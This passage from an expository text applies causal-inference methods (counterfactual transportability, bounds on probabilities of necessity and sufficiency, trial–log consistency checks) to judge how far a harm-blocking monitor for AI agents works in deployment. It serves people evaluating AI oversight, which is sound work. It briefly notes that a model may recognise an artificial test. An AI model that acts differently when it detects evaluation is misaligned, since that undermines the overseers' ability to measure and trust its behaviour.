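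A numerical example from Boyarsky and colleagues can be adapted to the monitor. Suppose the monitor lowers the harm rate by 6 points in a trial with short tasks and no internet access, and by 18 points in a trial with long tasks and internet access. The deployed agent will do short tasks with internet access. If the effects of task length and internet access add up, together they account for the extra 12 points, but the trials don't show how much is due to internet access. If the company also assumes that neither condition changes the reduction by more than 10 points, internet access adds between 2 and 10 points, so the monitor would lower the harm rate in deployment by 8 to 16 points. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range.

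### Why PN may differ when every average agrees

Suppose 60% of flagged sessions end in harm with the monitor off and 10% with it on, both in the evaluation and in deployment. No trial could show a closer match, but the two settings can still differ in their mix of response types, meaning the shares of sessions that would end in harm only with the monitor off, only with it on, either way, or not at all.

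| Response type among flagged sessions | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by the safeguard | 50% | 60% |
| Harm induced by the safeguard | 0% | 10% |
| Harm either way | 10% | 0% |
| Safe either way | 40% | 30% |

This could happen if the test environment automatically undoes any half-finished task, so that halting a task never causes damage, but some blocks come too late. In deployment, commands would wait for approval, so every block would come in time, but halting a task would sometimes corrupt the customer's records.

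Evaluators could find the values in the middle column by running paired replays. They would correctly report that PN for flagged sessions is 0.83 in the test environment and that the monitor never caused a loss there. But in deployment, PN is 1, and the monitor caused every loss that occurred in flagged sessions while it was on.

The limits on PN do carry over to the deployed system, since they depend only on the harm rates. A developer can say that the monitor would have averted between 83% and 100% of the harms in flagged live sessions that ran without it. To claim exactly 83%, the developer needs a reason to believe that the response types are the same in deployment as in evaluation, which matching averages don't provide.

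### Counterfactual transportability

In *Counterfactual Transportability*, Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2022) work out when a third-layer (counterfactual) claim about one setting, the target, follows from data collected in others. Analysts draw a causal diagram for each setting and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ from the one in the target. A variable's mechanism is the equation that computes it and the distribution of its background noise, so leaving a variable unmarked assumes that both are the same as in the target.

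If harm is unmarked, sessions with the same recorded causes have the same mix of response types in evaluation and deployment, which is a stronger condition than equal harm rates. The flagged sessions in the table above violate it because halting a task has different consequences in the two environments. To defend this condition, a developer would have to compare how the systems work, such as how each handles an interrupted task.

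The CTFTR algorithm takes the diagrams and a list of the available logs and experiments. It returns a formula for the claim, and reports failure only when no formula exists without further assumptions. One example is the effect of compulsory schooling on wellbeing in the United States, apart from its effect through income. Data from the United States show how wellbeing depends on schooling and income, and an Australian experiment shows how schooling changes income. Neither source is enough alone, but the effect can be calculated from both together if schooling affects income in the same way in both countries.

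A company could use the same method to find out how much blocking alone achieves in deployment. In an earlier example, 20% of sessions in the evaluation were careless with the monitor off. Suppose the live log shows that careless sessions end in harm 30% of the time without the monitor and 12% of the time with it, while careful ones do so 1% of the time either way. Blocking alone would then lower the live harm rate by

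0.20 × (0.30 − 0.12) + 0.80 × (0.01 − 0.01) = 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The result can hold even if careless behaviour has different consequences in the evaluation and in deployment, because the harm rates come from the live log. But users must respond to the monitor in the same way in both, and no hidden cause can link harm with either carelessness or the choice of setting. The result can also hold if operators switch the monitor on when they expect carelessness. This would bias the share of careless sessions in the live log, so the company takes that share from the evaluation.

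Like the earlier algorithms, CTFTR fails for PN, PS and the prevented share, no matter how many environments supply data. An unmarked diagram implies that the prevented share among comparable sessions is the same in the evaluation and in deployment, but it doesn't determine the value. If evaluators have found that value in the test environment another way, such as with paired replays, they can apply it to live sessions. In the running example, if the monitor prevents harm in exactly half of flagged sessions and affects no others, PN is 0.60 in the evaluation and 0.31 in deployment, because flagged sessions are less common in deployment.

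When no formula gives the exact result for a new environment, evidence from other environments can still put limits on it. Park and Lee derive such limits for the average outcome of each action an agent could take in the new environment, and use them to discard actions that can't be the best. A company could use this method to rule out a monitor setting before trying it on customers. The limits apply to averages, so they don't show which past harms the monitor would have prevented.

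### Combining a trial with a log of different sessions

The formulas that combine a trial with a deployment log assume that both describe the same population of sessions. If the populations differ, the formulas can return a range that excludes the true value.

If operators leave the monitor off in a random 20% of sessions in the deployment where it flags 3%, about 1.0% of all logged sessions have the monitor off and end in harm, and 2.7% have it on and end in harm. An analyst combining these figures with the original trial's harm rates, 10% without the monitor and 4% with it, would conclude that PS, the share of safe monitored sessions that would have ended in harm without the monitor, is between 0.08 and 0.12. Reweighting the trial to match the live sessions gives a range of 0.016 to 0.051. The first range is too high because the trial's tasks were more dangerous than the live ones, and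 the analyst counted that extra danger as harm the monitor prevented.

Tian and Pearl give the full version of the earlier check on whether a trial and a log match, which must hold whatever the response types:

P(on, harm) ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 − P(on, safe)

P(off, harm) ≤ h₀ ≤ 1 − P(off, safe)

Here h₁ and h₀ are the trial's harm rates with the monitor on and off, and the other terms come from the log. The upper and lower limits on h₁ differ by the share of sessions with the monitor off, here 20 percentage points. The trial's h₁ of 4% lies between the limits of 2.7% and 22.7%, and its h₀ of 10% is also within its limits, so these inequalities don't reveal the mismatch.

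An analyst who is sure that the monitor never causes harm can detect the mismatch with the stricter test for monotonicity. The live rate of 3.7% fails this test because it is below the trial's h₁ of 4%. After reweighting, h₁ is 3.4% and h₀ is 4.9%, so the live rate lies between them and passes.

Checking each group separately can reveal a mismatch that doesn't show in the totals. In the trial, 10% of flagged sessions end in harm with the monitor on. If 14% of flagged live sessions had the monitor on and ended in harm, the flagged sessions in the trial and in deployment couldn't be of the same kind. Because flagged sessions are rare in deployment, this would add only 0.4 points to the overall figure, which could still pass the check.

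Data can pass every check and still be mismatched. In the earlier example where a trial and a log gave a PN of exactly 1, the calculation used the trial's harm rate of 4% with the monitor on. If live tasks were riskier and the true live rate with the monitor on were 7%, the lower limit on PN would be 0.5, even though the data satisfy all of the inequalities.

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the trial within the deployment. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release new technology in phases anyway. If the company chooses at random which customers get the monitor first, the customers still waiting form a comparison group. Both groups use the same product version and send real requests, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. Logs from customers outside the trial can then supply the other half of the combined bounds,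 provided that the company also chose the trial's customers at random.
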